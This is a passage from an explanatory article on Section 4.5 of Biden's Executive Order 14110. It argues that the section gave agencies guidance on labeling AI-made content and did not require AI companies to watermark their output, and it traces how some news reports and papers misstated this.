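# Section 4.5 of Executive Order 14110 and the false belief that it made AI companies watermark their output

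## What the order was, and what a president can require of companies

Section 4.5 of President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on artificial intelligence covers AI-made content. In it, Biden asked the Commerce Department for a report and guidance on how to identify such content, and told the White House budget office to issue guidance to federal agencies on labeling and authenticating their own official content. The order did not make AI companies watermark what their systems produce, though some news reports, and later some research papers, have stated that it did.

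Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office. The official text, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), runs to more than forty printed pages and covers biological weapons, visas for researchers, patents and civil rights, among other subjects. Most of it requires named officials to write reports, propose rules or publish guidance within a set number of days. Near the beginning, Biden also promised that the administration itself would "help develop effective labeling and content provenance mechanisms," so that Americans could tell when AI had generated something.

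### Whom an executive order binds

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. A House of Representatives committee wrote in 1957 that such orders govern what officials and agencies do and "usually affect private individuals only indirectly." The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* reproduces this passage as a widely accepted description. The indirect effect can still be large, because a president can tell an agency to write a regulation, and a regulation binds companies. But the agency needs a law that lets it regulate the matter.

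The same limit applies to the president. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a later report from the same research service, explains that an order has legal effect only if the president draws on a power that comes from the Constitution or from Congress. Orders on domestic matters seldom rest on the Constitution alone. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, from 1952. President Truman had ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep them running through a strike during the Korean War. The steel companies sued and won because the Supreme Court found neither a statute nor a constitutional provision that allowed the seizure.

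Where Congress has granted the power, an order can quickly impose requirements on private firms. Richards gives the example of the Defense Production Act, which lets a president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense and require firms to put defense contracts first. In April 2020 Trump invoked it to keep meat and poultry plants open during the pandemic.

Biden used this route too, in Section 4.2 of the order. That section relies on the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful models to report to the government, and on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for planned rules on cloud-computing providers. Section 4.5 cites no statute, which is a fairly good sign that its drafters did not mean to bind companies there.

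The other way a president can impose requirements on companies is through federal spending. An agency can attach conditions to a grant or contract, and a firm that wants the money accepts them. In Section 4.4, for example, Biden told agencies that fund life-sciences research to require, as a condition of funding, that researchers buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a screening framework. Section 4.5 has a much weaker provision, which asked the council in charge of federal purchasing rules to "consider" amending them. Even a binding purchasing rule would have covered only companies that sell to the government.

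### One image, marked and unmarked

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a photograph of a flooded subway station and posts the result online. What can a stranger who sees the picture find out about it?

If the company behind the generator uses an invisible watermark, its software has altered the image in a pattern too faint for people to notice but detectable by a program designed to find it. The pattern is part of the image itself, so it may well survive a screenshot or a change of file format, although someone who tries to destroy it will often succeed.

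The company might instead attach provenance data, a record of which tool made the file and what edits followed. A cryptographic signature on the record exposes later tampering. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, an industry group whose steering committee includes Google, OpenAI and Sony. A signed record can carry more detail than a watermark, but it is easier to lose, since a screenshot of the subway picture doesn't copy the record. Signed records also work for content made without AI. A news agency can sign a genuine photograph to show that it comes from the agency, which is called content authentication.

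If a picture has neither a watermark nor a record of its origin, a viewer can only guess whether AI made it, usually with the help of a classifier, software that looks for statistical traces of AI generation. Detection means judging after the fact whether something is AI-generated, either by finding a watermark or by statistics alone. Classifiers often mislabel human work as AI-generated, and they are easy to evade. OpenAI released one and later took it down. The absence of a watermark doesn't prove much either, because the picture may come from a generator that doesn't add one.

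People in policy debates use "watermarking" to refer to different sets of these methods. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) examines 49 bills, laws and official documents from the United States and the European Union. In some, the word meant an invisible pattern. In others it also included metadata, or covered every way of tracing content. So a sentence like "the order deals with watermarking" can mean several things, even among people who understand the law correctly.

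The order defines both key terms. Section 3(ee) defines synthetic content as "information, such as images, videos, audio clips, and text," that algorithms, including AI, have "significantly modified or generated." This is broad enough to cover text, and also a photograph that somebody has heavily edited with software that involves no AI. Section 3(gg) defines watermarking as "embedding information, which is typically difficult to remove, into outputs created by AI," to verify that the output is authentic or trace its "provenance, modifications, or conveyance." This definition covers only AI output, and a record of a file's history that is lost in a screenshot fits it poorly because the record is so easy to remove. Both definitions apply "for purposes of this order," and neither requires anybody to do anything. They set what the terms mean in the clauses where Biden assigned tasks to officials.

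OpenAI had developed a watermark for text, but in 2024, with the order in force, it reportedly left ChatGPT's output unmarked, partly because it feared losing users. In a survey that Fábrega and colleagues cite, 30 percent of users said they would stop using ChatGPT if it watermarked its text. If the order had required companies to watermark their output, OpenAI would not have had the choice to leave its text unmarked.

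### What fifteen companies had promised

Companies made voluntary commitments on watermarking in 2023, before the order was issued. On July 21, the White House announced pledges from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On September 12, it added eight more, listed in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. In the same announcement, the White House called the pledges a "bridge to government action" and said an executive order was on its way.

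Each group made eight commitments, and the fifth concerns AI-generated content. In the July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agree to develop and deploy mechanisms "including robust provenance, watermarking, or both, for AI-generated audio or visual content." They also promise tools that let people check whether a piece of content came from the company's system.

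This is a good deal less than a promise to watermark everything:

- A company could keep its word with provenance data and no watermark.
- Text is not covered.
- Neither is material that people can easily tell from reality, or that is meant to be recognizable as AI, such as the default voice of an assistant.
- The pledge attaches only to systems that a company releases after it has its watermarking ready, and it sets no date for that.

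The scope was narrower still, because where the July commitments mention particular models, they apply only to those more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and, for images, DALL-E 2. For the September group, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead compares a new model with the most advanced one the same company has produced, which makes sense for a firm like Salesforce or Adobe whose models might never lead the industry.

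A company that broke the promise might face legal action. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, a law firm's analysis of the July pledges, argues that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, can act against a company that breaks a public promise to consumers, since that is a form of deception. State authorities have nearly identical powers. The FTC has previously acted against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy programs for data from Europe. According to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*, it later warned that companies selling access to their AI models must honor commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made."

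Kelley Drye concedes that words like "developing" and "prioritizing" give companies leeway in the pledges, and the watermarking pledge seems to be among the harder ones to enforce, for the reasons just listed. The FTC would also be enforcing only a company's own statement, so it would have no such claim against a company that had promised nothing. In July, the White House itself called the commitments "only a first step" and wrote that managing AI's risks would take "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement."

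### Why a duty would probably have needed a statute

Biden could hardly have imposed watermarking by executive order alone. The Constitution gives the president no general power over what commercial software puts into a picture, and the Defense Production Act, whose powers include prioritizing contracts and allocating materials, is an awkward basis for requiring a permanent mark on every consumer's images. Congress had not forbidden such an order, and in *Youngstown* Justice Robert Jackson described a "zone of twilight" where Congress is silent and a president may sometimes act. But even there the president needs some independent power, and it is difficult to see which one would have applied. California requires AI providers to disclose AI-made content through a statute, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes.

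A statute would not have solved a second problem, the First Amendment, which limits Congress as well as the president. American courts treat an order to speak much as they treat an order to keep quiet. The Supreme Court's doctrine goes back to its 1943 decision on compulsory flag salutes, according to the *Texas Law Review* essay *The Law of Compelled Speech*. A Georgia court had relied on similar grounds in 1894 to strike down a law that made employers explain in writing why they had dismissed a worker. A law that makes a company embed the message "AI made this" in its output arguably compels speech too.

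Much then depends on how strictly a court looks at the law. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out three standards:

| Standard | When it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The default when a law dictates what someone says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; laws rarely survive |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
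| *Zauderer* | Commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome; most laws survive |

Supporters of a watermarking duty would ask courts to apply *Zauderer*. Whether a company's model generated a file is a matter of fact, and the mark need not express any opinion about AI. Courts have upheld labels that tell shoppers which country their meat comes from, and a watermark similarly tells viewers where a picture comes from. Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are in practice easier on disclosures that tell users how a product works than on those that make a company call its own product harmful. A watermark that states only a file's origin belongs in the first group.

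Opponents of mandatory watermarks argue that a picture or a poem is expression, unlike a cut of beef. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that AI output has full protection because the public has a right to receive information whatever its origin. The free-speech group FIRE applies the point to watermarks in *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*. It argues that forced speech is suspect even when it is "just metadata," and that a duty to mark nearly all AI-made media is not tailored to any particular harm. FIRE also objects that fraudsters will use tools that leave no mark, and that their fakes will then look more trustworthy because the public will have learned to read an unmarked picture as a real one. This practical objection to blanket duties seems more serious than the constitutional one, and it would hold even if the constitutional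 argument failed.

The closest pending case concerns a different disclosure. The AI company xAI sued over a California law, AB 2013, that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case goes on. He treated the summaries as commercial speech but applied the *Central Hudson* test rather than the less demanding *Zauderer* test, partly because the Supreme Court has used *Zauderer* only against misleading advertising. He also warned that xAI might still win. The case is now before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A watermarking requirement might fit *Zauderer* somewhat better because its purpose is to prevent deception, but the deception is usually by a user rather than the company.

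A duty limited to realistic images, video and audio would probably stand a fair chance in court, but its chances would be much poorer if it extended to all AI-written text. Louisiana's governor vetoed a bill on AI-made content before any court could rule on it, citing First Amendment concerns and the need for further study of the technology, as Fábrega and colleagues note.

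## What Section 4.5 told each part of the government to do

Section 4.5 of the Biden Administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gives instructions only to people who work for the federal government, so it never raised a First Amendment problem. Its opening sentence has two aims. The first is to "foster capabilities for identifying and labeling synthetic content produced by AI systems," no matter whose systems they are. The second is to establish where digital content comes from, whether or not AI made it, but only for content produced by the government or on its behalf.

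Section 4.5 has four clauses. Two assign work to the Secretary of Commerce, one to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and one to the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which is in charge of purchasing rules.

| Clause | Who acts | What they must do | Time allowed | Latest date | Whom the result binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Commerce | Report on standards and tools for six purposes | 240 days from the order | June 26, 2024 | Nobody |
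| (b) | Commerce, with OMB | Develop guidance on existing tools and practices | 180 days from the report | December 23, 2024 | Nobody |
| (c) | OMB | Issue guidance to agencies on labeling and authenticating their own content | 180 days from Commerce's guidance | June 21, 2025 | Federal agencies, as far as OMB chose |
| (d) | The Council | Consider amending the purchasing rules | No limit | None | Nobody, unless the Council changed the rules |

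### From a survey to official photographs

Clause (a) asked Commerce to survey the field and report to the director of OMB and the president's national security adviser. The six purposes were:

- confirming that content is authentic and recording where it came from
- labeling synthetic content, "such as using watermarking"
- telling whether a given piece of content is synthetic
- stopping AI from making child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of real people without their consent
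- testing the software for all of this
- auditing and maintaining synthetic content

Section 4.5 mentions watermarking as an example of one of these purposes, in its instructions for a report that one part of the government had to submit to another. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce's standards agency, describes the task the same way on its web page *Synthetic Content* (2023), where it presents its own work as a contribution to the Secretary's report.

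Commerce's next job was to develop guidance "regarding the existing tools and practices" for authenticating content and detecting synthetic content. The guidance also had to include measures for the six purposes, so it would have dealt with labeling too. Biden did not specify who was supposed to follow it. The Congressional Research Service's guide to the order's deadlines, *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (2024), describes it as guidance "for adopting" the tools, which is a little stronger than the order's wording. Either way, it was advice. Some AI companies would probably have taken it, but a company that ignored it would have broken no rule.

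Only clause (c) leads fairly directly to anyone labeling anything. It told OMB to issue guidance to agencies for "labeling and authenticating" the official digital content that they "produce or publish," so that the public could have more confidence in it. In the flooded subway station example, the guidance might have told the Federal Emergency Management Agency to attach a signed record to a genuine photograph it posted, but it would not have applied to a fake that a private person posted.

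Biden instructed OMB to issue guidance to agencies on labeling their content, and OMB could decide how much to require and how much only to recommend. It is therefore also a mistake, though a smaller one, to think that he ordered the agencies themselves to label their content. The guidance would not have covered the whole government either, because the order's definition of "agency" leaves out independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission.

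The dates in the table come from the Congressional Research Service and assume that everyone used all the time available. On that schedule the three steps take 600 days, but the order lasted only 448. Commerce's guidance was due four weeks before Trump revoked the order, and OMB's was due five months after. Each period began only when the previous step was complete, so an early or late report from Commerce would have shifted the later dates. Outsiders could have done little about a delay, because Section 13 of the order gives them no right to enforce it against the government.

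### How the order binds companies where it does

In Section 4.2, which rests on the Defense Production Act, Biden wrote that Commerce "shall require" certain companies to report to the government. The duty falls on companies that are developing, or intend to develop, what the order calls dual-use foundation models. These are large models with broad training that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by helping amateurs make biological weapons. Such a company has to report on three things:

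- its training plans, and how it protects the training process against sophisticated attackers
- who owns and holds the model's weights (the numbers that determine what the model produces), and how the company protects them
- the results of safety tests in which people deliberately look for dangerous behavior

Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power. Commerce had 90 days to put these requirements in place.

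Until Commerce set its own criteria, the reporting rules in Section 4.2 applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that no model had yet passed the first threshold and that OpenAI's GPT-4 fell just short. So even these rules, which did bind companies, at first applied mainly to those planning a larger model than any that existed. The rules also didn't cover marking content, so a company could have filed every required report and left all of its output unmarked.

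Section 4.5 places no such requirement on companies. The words "company" and "developer" do not appear in it, and it sets no threshold for which firms it covers. It also sets no penalty and cites no statute that could supply one. Section 4.2 doesn't specify a penalty either, but it invokes the Defense Production Act, which has its own.

Section 4.3, on power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure, is perhaps an even better comparison, because it also begins with guidance. Biden first told the Secretary of Homeland Security to work NIST's framework for managing AI risks into safety guidelines for the owners of such infrastructure. He then told officials to take steps for the government "to mandate such guidelines, or appropriate portions thereof," through regulation or other action, a step that Section 4.5 does not include. According to the Congressional Research Service, that second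 step was due on December 23, 2024, the same day as Commerce's guidance on synthetic content.

Lawyers who read the order for clients sorted it the same way. The law firm Steptoe listed four requirements for private companies: the reports on powerful models, the reports on computing clusters, and two planned rules for cloud providers with foreign customers. It listed content authentication separately, among the directives to agencies.

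### Every mention of watermarks and labels

The word "watermark," in any form, appears three times in the whole order, and "label" five times. Two passages contain both words, so there are six passages to check. Three are in Section 4.5: the opening sentence, the second item in Commerce's report and the clause on OMB's guidance. The fourth is the definition of watermarking in Section 3. The fifth is the administration's promise in Section 2(a) to help with labeling, which does not specify who would have to use the results.

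The remaining passage, in Section 10.1 on agencies' own use of AI, comes closest to an instruction to watermark. Biden gave OMB 150 days to issue general guidance to agencies, including recommendations on "reasonable steps to watermark or otherwise label output from generative AI." This is the only part of the order under which anyone might watermark something, and it would be an agency acting on a recommendation. In the same list, Biden asked for "required minimum risk-management practices" where AI affects people's rights or safety, so the choice of "recommendations" for watermarks looks deliberate.

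### Could purchasing rules have created a mandate?

The strongest case for a mandate in Section 4.5 rests on clause (d). The federal government buys a great deal of software. If the Council had written Commerce's guidance into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most federal purchases, every AI company that wanted to sell to an agency would have had to comply. A company that marked output for its government customers might then have found it simplest to mark everyone's.

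Purchasing rules can force companies to use labels. According to GovWin's *Trump’s Cybersecurity Order Adjusts Requirements for Software, AI and Other Technologies*, a later order directs the Council to require a "Cyber Trust Mark" label on internet-connected consumer devices by January 4, 2027. The law firm PilieroMazza explains that this requirement applies to vendors to the federal government. However, a manufacturer is unlikely to make a separate unlabeled version for everyone else.

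Biden's wording in clause (d) is much weaker than that. The Council "shall, as appropriate and consistent with applicable law, consider amending" the rules. It could have met this duty by discussing the idea and dropping it. The phrase "as appropriate" gives it even more discretion, and the clause sets no deadline for starting. Presidents use stronger wording when they want a term in every contract. Gibson Dunn's *New Executive Order Imposes DEI Certification Requirements on Federal Contractors and Subcontractors* describes a 2026 order on diversity programs that directs the same Council to amend the same rules to include a mandatory clause, and gives agencies 30 days to start using it.

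It is also unclear how far a purchasing rule based on Section 4.5 would have reached. The Council was to take account of the section's guidance, and the part of that guidance with a definite audience was about the government's own content. The section's opening sentence extends this to content that others produce on the government's behalf. The most natural rule would therefore have required, for example, a production company making a public-health video for an agency to label or sign the video. It would not have covered the pictures that an image generator makes for its private customers.

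The other half of the argument is that official standards tend to become requirements. Something like this happened while the order was in force, but under Section 10.1. On March 28, 2024, OMB issued the general guidance that Biden had asked for in that section, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). OMB wrote that agencies "are encouraged" to put certain terms in their contracts for generative AI, including one that the model be able to label its content or establish its provenance, "as appropriate and technologically feasible."

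Six months later, on September 24, OMB turned this encouragement into a requirement for agencies. Under *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), its memo on buying AI, agencies "must include contractual requirements for vendors" to make realistic audio, images and video identifiable as AI-generated, for example through watermarks or signed metadata. The output also had to be traceable to the particular model that made it.

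This is the best evidence for the purchasing argument, and it shows that a federal watermarking requirement of a sort was possible without a regulation. But OMB based the memo on a purchasing instruction in Section 10.1 and on a statute, the Advancing American AI Act, and did not cite Section 4.5 as authority. The requirement was also narrow:

- It left out text.
- It covered only general-purpose generative AI for use across several parts of an agency or several agencies. For other generative AI contracts, OMB merely encouraged the same terms.
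- A vendor could use signed metadata and no watermark.
- For most contracts, it applied only where the agency invited bids on or after March 23, 2025.

OMB said in a footnote that the memo governed agencies' own buying and "does not create rights or obligations for contractors or the public." A vendor's duty to mark its output would have come only from its contract. *OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition Will Impact Government Contractors*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, told contractors to expect such terms in the coming months, although updates to the purchasing regulation "may be years away."

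OMB rescinded the memo on April 3, 2025, eleven days after the marking requirement began to apply to most new contracts. The replacement, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), has no clause on marking AI output. Its closest provision directs agencies to determine whether some contracts should require vendors to disclose their own use of AI.

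## How guidance came to be reported as a requirement

Many of the first news reports on the order relied on a White House press summary, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), usually called the fact sheet. It covers Section 4.5 in three sentences. In the first, the White House promises standards and best practices for detecting AI-generated content and authenticating official content. According to the second, Commerce "will develop guidance for content authentication and watermarking to clearly label AI-generated content." According to the third, federal agencies "will use these tools" to show Americans that messages from their government are authentic, and so "set an example for the private sector and governments around the world."

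None of this is a requirement for companies, and the White House used plainer language where it meant one. The first item in the same list begins "Require that developers of the most powerful AI systems share their safety test results." Still, the three sentences differ from Section 4.5, as the Federal Register (2023) printed it, in ways that make a misreading easier:

- The second sentence doesn't specify whose content would carry a label, or who would attach it. In Section 4.5, the only labeling guidance with a named audience is for agencies, about their own content.
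- Watermarking appears in Section 4.5 as an example, inside a list of topics for a report. In the fact sheet it is one of the two subjects of Commerce's guidance.
- In the fact sheet, agencies "will use" the tools. In the order, they were only to receive guidance from OMB.
- Section 4.5 contains nothing about setting an example for the private sector.

Biden's speech at the signing was even looser. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden and Vice President Harris on the Administration's Commitment* (2023), he says that everyone has a right to know when AI has generated or altered what they hear or watch, and that thanks to the order, Commerce will "help develop standards to watermark and clearly label AI-generated content." That is close enough to the order's text, but he then promises that when your loved ones hear your voice on the phone, "they'll know it's really you." That would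 require every voice-cloning tool, including the ones scammers use, to mark its output, and nothing in the order could have made that happen.

### A news day without the text

Reporters had a summary of the order well before they had its text. On Sunday, October 29, an administration official briefed them by phone on condition of anonymity, according to an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2023). The next day, Axios' *Biden's "aggressive" AI order will make firms share some test data* (2023) cited the fact sheet hours before the signing. In *White House rolls out comprehensive executive order on AI*, Caitlin Andrews of the International Association of Privacy Professionals also describes a fact sheet "released prior to the text of the order."

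The signing ceremony ran from 2:45 to 3:08 p.m. Gizmodo obtained a copy of the order and updated its story with details from it at 4:45, but the White House did not publish the full text until Monday evening, according to Digiday's *Biden's new executive order marks another inflection point for AI*. By then, many outlets had already run their main stories.

Some writers kept using the fact sheet, a summary of the order, after the order itself was available. The Markup's *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address*, from November 1, 2023, annotates the fact sheet. Others quoted the fact sheet as if it were the order. An MIT Technology Review article, which the research institute TRAILS reprinted as *The Inside Scoop on Watermarking and Content Authentication*, attributes the line about setting an example for the private sector to "the key part of the EO." NAB Amplify, a site for broadcasters,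 presents two phrases from the fact sheet as the White House's directives.

### What the coverage said

Two publications wrongly reported the guidance as a requirement. Tom's Guide, a consumer-technology site, wrote in *President Biden issues major executive order on AI* that Commerce "will require that AI-generated content carries a watermark." The article cites the White House press release, and the error probably came from rewording the fact sheet's sentence, which described guidance for both content authentication and watermarking. Tom's Guide kept "guidance" for authentication, in a separate sentence, and turned watermarking into a requirement.

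The other outright error is in *White House Moves to Regulate AI*, from the online-education company DeepLearning.AI. Its summary of the safety rules says that "developers must watermark generated outputs and share results of safety tests." The order did require developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results, but it did not require any developer to watermark outputs.

A larger group of reports was unclear on this point without quite stating the error. Andrews wrote that the order "asks that companies put watermarks on generated AI content," although Section 4.5 contains no request to companies. Plagiarism Today's *President Biden Signs Executive Order Calling for AI Watermarking* has a vague headline. The article correctly says that Commerce would develop guidance, but it also predicts that agencies will write guidelines that AI companies "would have to follow down the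 road."

In the ABC News article *Biden executive order imposes new rules for AI. Here's what they are*, Zahn (2023) misleadingly reported that a new standard "would codify the use of watermarks." Two paragraphs later, he correctly explained that the industry guidance would work as "suggestions rather than mandates" and that firms could set it aside. Someone who read to the end would have come away with the right idea about companies. But Zahn also wrote that the White House would require federal agencies to use the markers, which is the smaller error about Section 4.5. This error is more excusable because the wording of the fact sheet comes close to it.

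Most of the other articles reported guidance, not a requirement. The Associated Press wrote that Commerce "is to issue guidance to label and watermark AI-generated content," and Fortune and PBS's *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development*, among others, used its wording. ABA Journal's *Biden's executive order on AI has 'extensive to-do list' for Homeland Security* says Commerce is responsible for "developing guidance." The Independent's *Biden reacts to watching deepfakes of himself* follows the speech and says Commerce is working on standards. Gizmodo's *Biden Issues Nation's First AI Executive Order* correctly uses the word "require" for the Secretary of Commerce's duty to develop guidance.

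Several writers went further and told readers that there was no mandate:

- In the New York Times, Sanger and Kang (2023), in *Biden to Issue First Regulations on Artificial Intelligence Systems*, wrote that the order would include "recommendations, but not requirements" that AI-made photos, video and audio carry watermarks.
- Digiday explained that the order "can't require companies to adhere to any certain standards" for watermarking.
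- MIT Technology Review reported that the order "falls short of requiring industry players or government agencies to use this technology," which corrects both errors at once.
- Tech & Learning's *President Biden's AI Executive Order Won't Fix AI in Schools* warned teachers that Biden "is not requiring companies to add watermarks, just recommending it," so students could go on generating unmarked text.

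The Times and Tech & Learning are a little generous to the order even so, since Section 4.5 itself contains no recommendation to companies.

The Times report is the most telling of these because Sanger and Kang wrote it before the signing and noted that the administration had not released the order's language. They still got the main point right, presumably because officials had explained it to them. Accusing the White House of passing off guidance as a rule would therefore be unfair.

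Specialists mostly read the section correctly too. In *White House AI Executive Order Takes On Complexity of Content Integrity Issues*, DiResta and Willner (2023) describe guidance to agencies about the government's own content. They object that the administration relied too heavily on technical fixes when some developers would never adopt watermarks, least of all people misusing open-source models. The law firm Jenner & Block, in its client note *Byte-Sized Steps*, explains that Commerce's report leads to instructions for federal agencies, and it treats the companies' own promises as a separate and "non-binding commitment." Another firm, Manatt, writes in *Takeaways From the Biden Administration's Executive Order on AI* that the order encourages agencies to watermark their AI content, which is a fair description of Section 10.1. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development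 and Use*, the entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, states that the document "primarily applies to the government, rather than the private sector."

### How common the error was

Of about twenty news reports, explainers and client notes, only the articles from Tom's Guide and DeepLearning.AI state the error outright. The sample is small and not random, so "one in ten" would be too precise. It probably also overstates how often readers met the claim, because the Associated Press and the New York Times, which supply stories to other outlets, both had it right. Neither Tom's Guide nor DeepLearning.AI is a general news organization, although DeepLearning.AI's readers include many people who work on AI.

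The vaguer idea that Biden had "called for" watermarks, or asked companies for them, was more widespread, as was the belief that agencies would have to label their content.

There is little sign that the claim spread after the order was revoked in January 2025, though the revocation could have prompted headlines such as "Trump scraps AI watermark rule." Glover's *What You Need to Know About the Biden-Harris Executive Order on AI*, updated that February on the technology-jobs site Built In, describes Commerce's task accurately. It does, however, date the revocation to January 23, when Trump signed his replacement order. A commentary in the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective complains that watermarking works but "companies just refuse to do their part," which suggests that its writer did not think the law had just stopped requiring it.

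### The claim in research papers

The claim also appears in academic writing, where a same-day deadline can't explain it. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) says in its introduction that the order "mandates 'state-of-the-art' provenance tools and cites watermarking explicitly." The order does mention watermarking, but Section 4.5 mandates no tools and doesn't contain the phrase "state-of-the-art," which the paper puts in quotation marks. The paper has since been revised to discuss events of 2026, and it still includes the sentence.

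Nemecek and colleagues may not have meant that companies had a legal duty. Later in the paper, they criticize American and European policymakers for assuming that industry will adopt watermarks voluntarily, and they quote the order's reference to "voluntary commitments" as an example. They argue that watermarking achieves little without shared tests, audits and penalties. The true history of Section 4.5 would have supported that argument better than the word "mandates" does. But a reader who stops at the introduction will conclude that the United States had some kind of watermarking law, and may well cite the paper for it.

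*SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), a survey of watermarking methods, uses the same verb correctly. It says the order "mandates" that government agencies produce a report within 240 days, which then feeds into guidance for agencies. It is slightly wrong to have several agencies write the report, which was Commerce's job in consultation with others, but it adds that Commerce would lead. It also describes the report, without quotation marks, as covering "state-of-the-art techniques," where the order's wording is "existing standards, tools, methods, and practices." The false quotation may have begun with a paraphrase like this one, though that is only a guess.

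Pierre Fernandez's doctoral thesis, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), mistakes voluntary commitments for an American regulation. It refers to "new regulations that impose watermarking" and cites sources from China, the European Union and California, along with one listed as "USA, 2023." The bibliography identifies the American source as the July 2023 White House document that sets out the companies' voluntary commitments, not the executive order. The thesis therefore shouldn't count as an example of the false claim about Section 4.5.

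### Why people misread it

The articles contain the mistake but not the reasoning behind it, so its cause can only be inferred. The most likely cause is that the fact sheet omits who would do the labeling. The best evidence is *On the Executive Order*, in which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz commented on the fact sheet first and then went back to add what the order itself said. His test for the watermarking item was whether it would require all AI content to be identifiable, and he wrote, "The fact sheet passes." After reading the order, he added that the full document "does not yet require such watermarking," and he thought a president lacked the power to require it anyway.

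Mowshowitz still saw a "clear expectation of requiring it later." That is a reasonable political forecast, but Section 4.5 gives it little support, because Biden included a step toward binding rules for critical infrastructure and left such a step out of this section.

The same gap worried critics on the right. Joel Thayer of the Digital Progress Institute, quoted in Conservative Daily News (2023), asked what would count as an AI label, what regulators could do about content without one, and whether they could "force companies to take down content." Section 4.5 gives regulators no such powers, but readers could not have learned that from the fact sheet.

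A second likely cause is that the order did require companies training the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and many outlets put this at or near the top of the same story. The DeepLearning.AI article uses a single "must" for both this real requirement and the false one about watermarks. Biden had also overstated the real requirement. He said in his speech that he would make companies "prove that their most powerful systems are safe before allowing them to be used," but the order made them report their test results and gave nobody the power to hold back a model. A listener who had heard that claim would hardly be surprised by a compulsory watermark.

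Tom's Guide also repeats an official's remark to CNBC that the order carries "the force of law," and infers that the government can now go after companies that abuse AI. But an executive order has that force for the officials it instructs, and it doesn't automatically bind private firms.

The companies' pledges from earlier in 2023 probably contributed as well. GDN Online's *White House unveils wide ranging action to mitigate AI risks* recalls that OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta had agreed to watermark AI content, says that the order "goes further than those commitments," and then describes what it "requires." Each statement is roughly true, but the order went further on safety testing, and a hurried reader could easily conclude that Biden had turned the watermarking promise into law. A Michigan Public (2023) photo caption similarly says that the new action "goes beyond" the voluntary commitments.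 DeepLearning.AI's *Bravo to AI Companies That Agreed to Voluntary Commitments* had already praised "the government's push to have major generative AI companies watermark their output." A writer who remembered the summer's news that way might not have checked whether the October order made watermarking compulsory.

Loose use of the word "watermark" seems to have mattered less. Gizmodo described labeling AI content as "a practice often referred to as watermarking," and if any label is a watermark, then guidance about labels on government press photos is a watermarking policy. That helps explain why watermarks appeared in headlines when they were one example in one item of a report, but not why a duty of federal officials was reported as a duty of private companies.

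## What the section produced, and which laws do bind companies

The best-known product of Section 4.5 is a survey of ways to mark and detect AI-made content. NIST released a draft on April 29, 2024, and published the final version, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST AI 100-4), that November. It covers the six purposes Biden listed in clause (a), in nearly the same words.

The document that anyone can download is a companion to the report that clause (a) required. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New Actions to Implement President Biden's Executive Order* called the draft "complementary to" a separate report for the White House.

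### What NIST concluded

NIST found that every technique has limits and none is enough alone. Cropping or compressing a picture can remove some invisible watermarks, and a simple find-and-replace can remove some from text, according to the summary by Fábrega and colleagues. Authors who want to sign records as themselves, rather than let their software sign, must obtain and look after their own cryptographic keys, which many people would find hard. NIST also saw little agreement on how to design labels or how well they work.

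NIST thought that software that looks for traces of AI in unmarked content might suit analysts at social media platforms and specialized organizations better than the general public. People with bad intentions often use freely available models, whose safeguards they can easily remove.

NIST's answer is to combine methods, for example by giving the flooded subway picture both a sturdy watermark and a signed record. But it warned that most of these approaches might be years away from widespread use on phones, and that marks can create false trust. A correctly signed photograph of a real flood still misleads people if someone posts it ten years later as news.

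The survey places no duty on companies. NIST described it as an overview of technical approaches and left regulation outside its scope. NIST also said it does not endorse the products the survey mentions. As Nemecek and colleagues point out, NIST has no power to regulate, so it couldn't have made the survey binding.

### What the revocation ended

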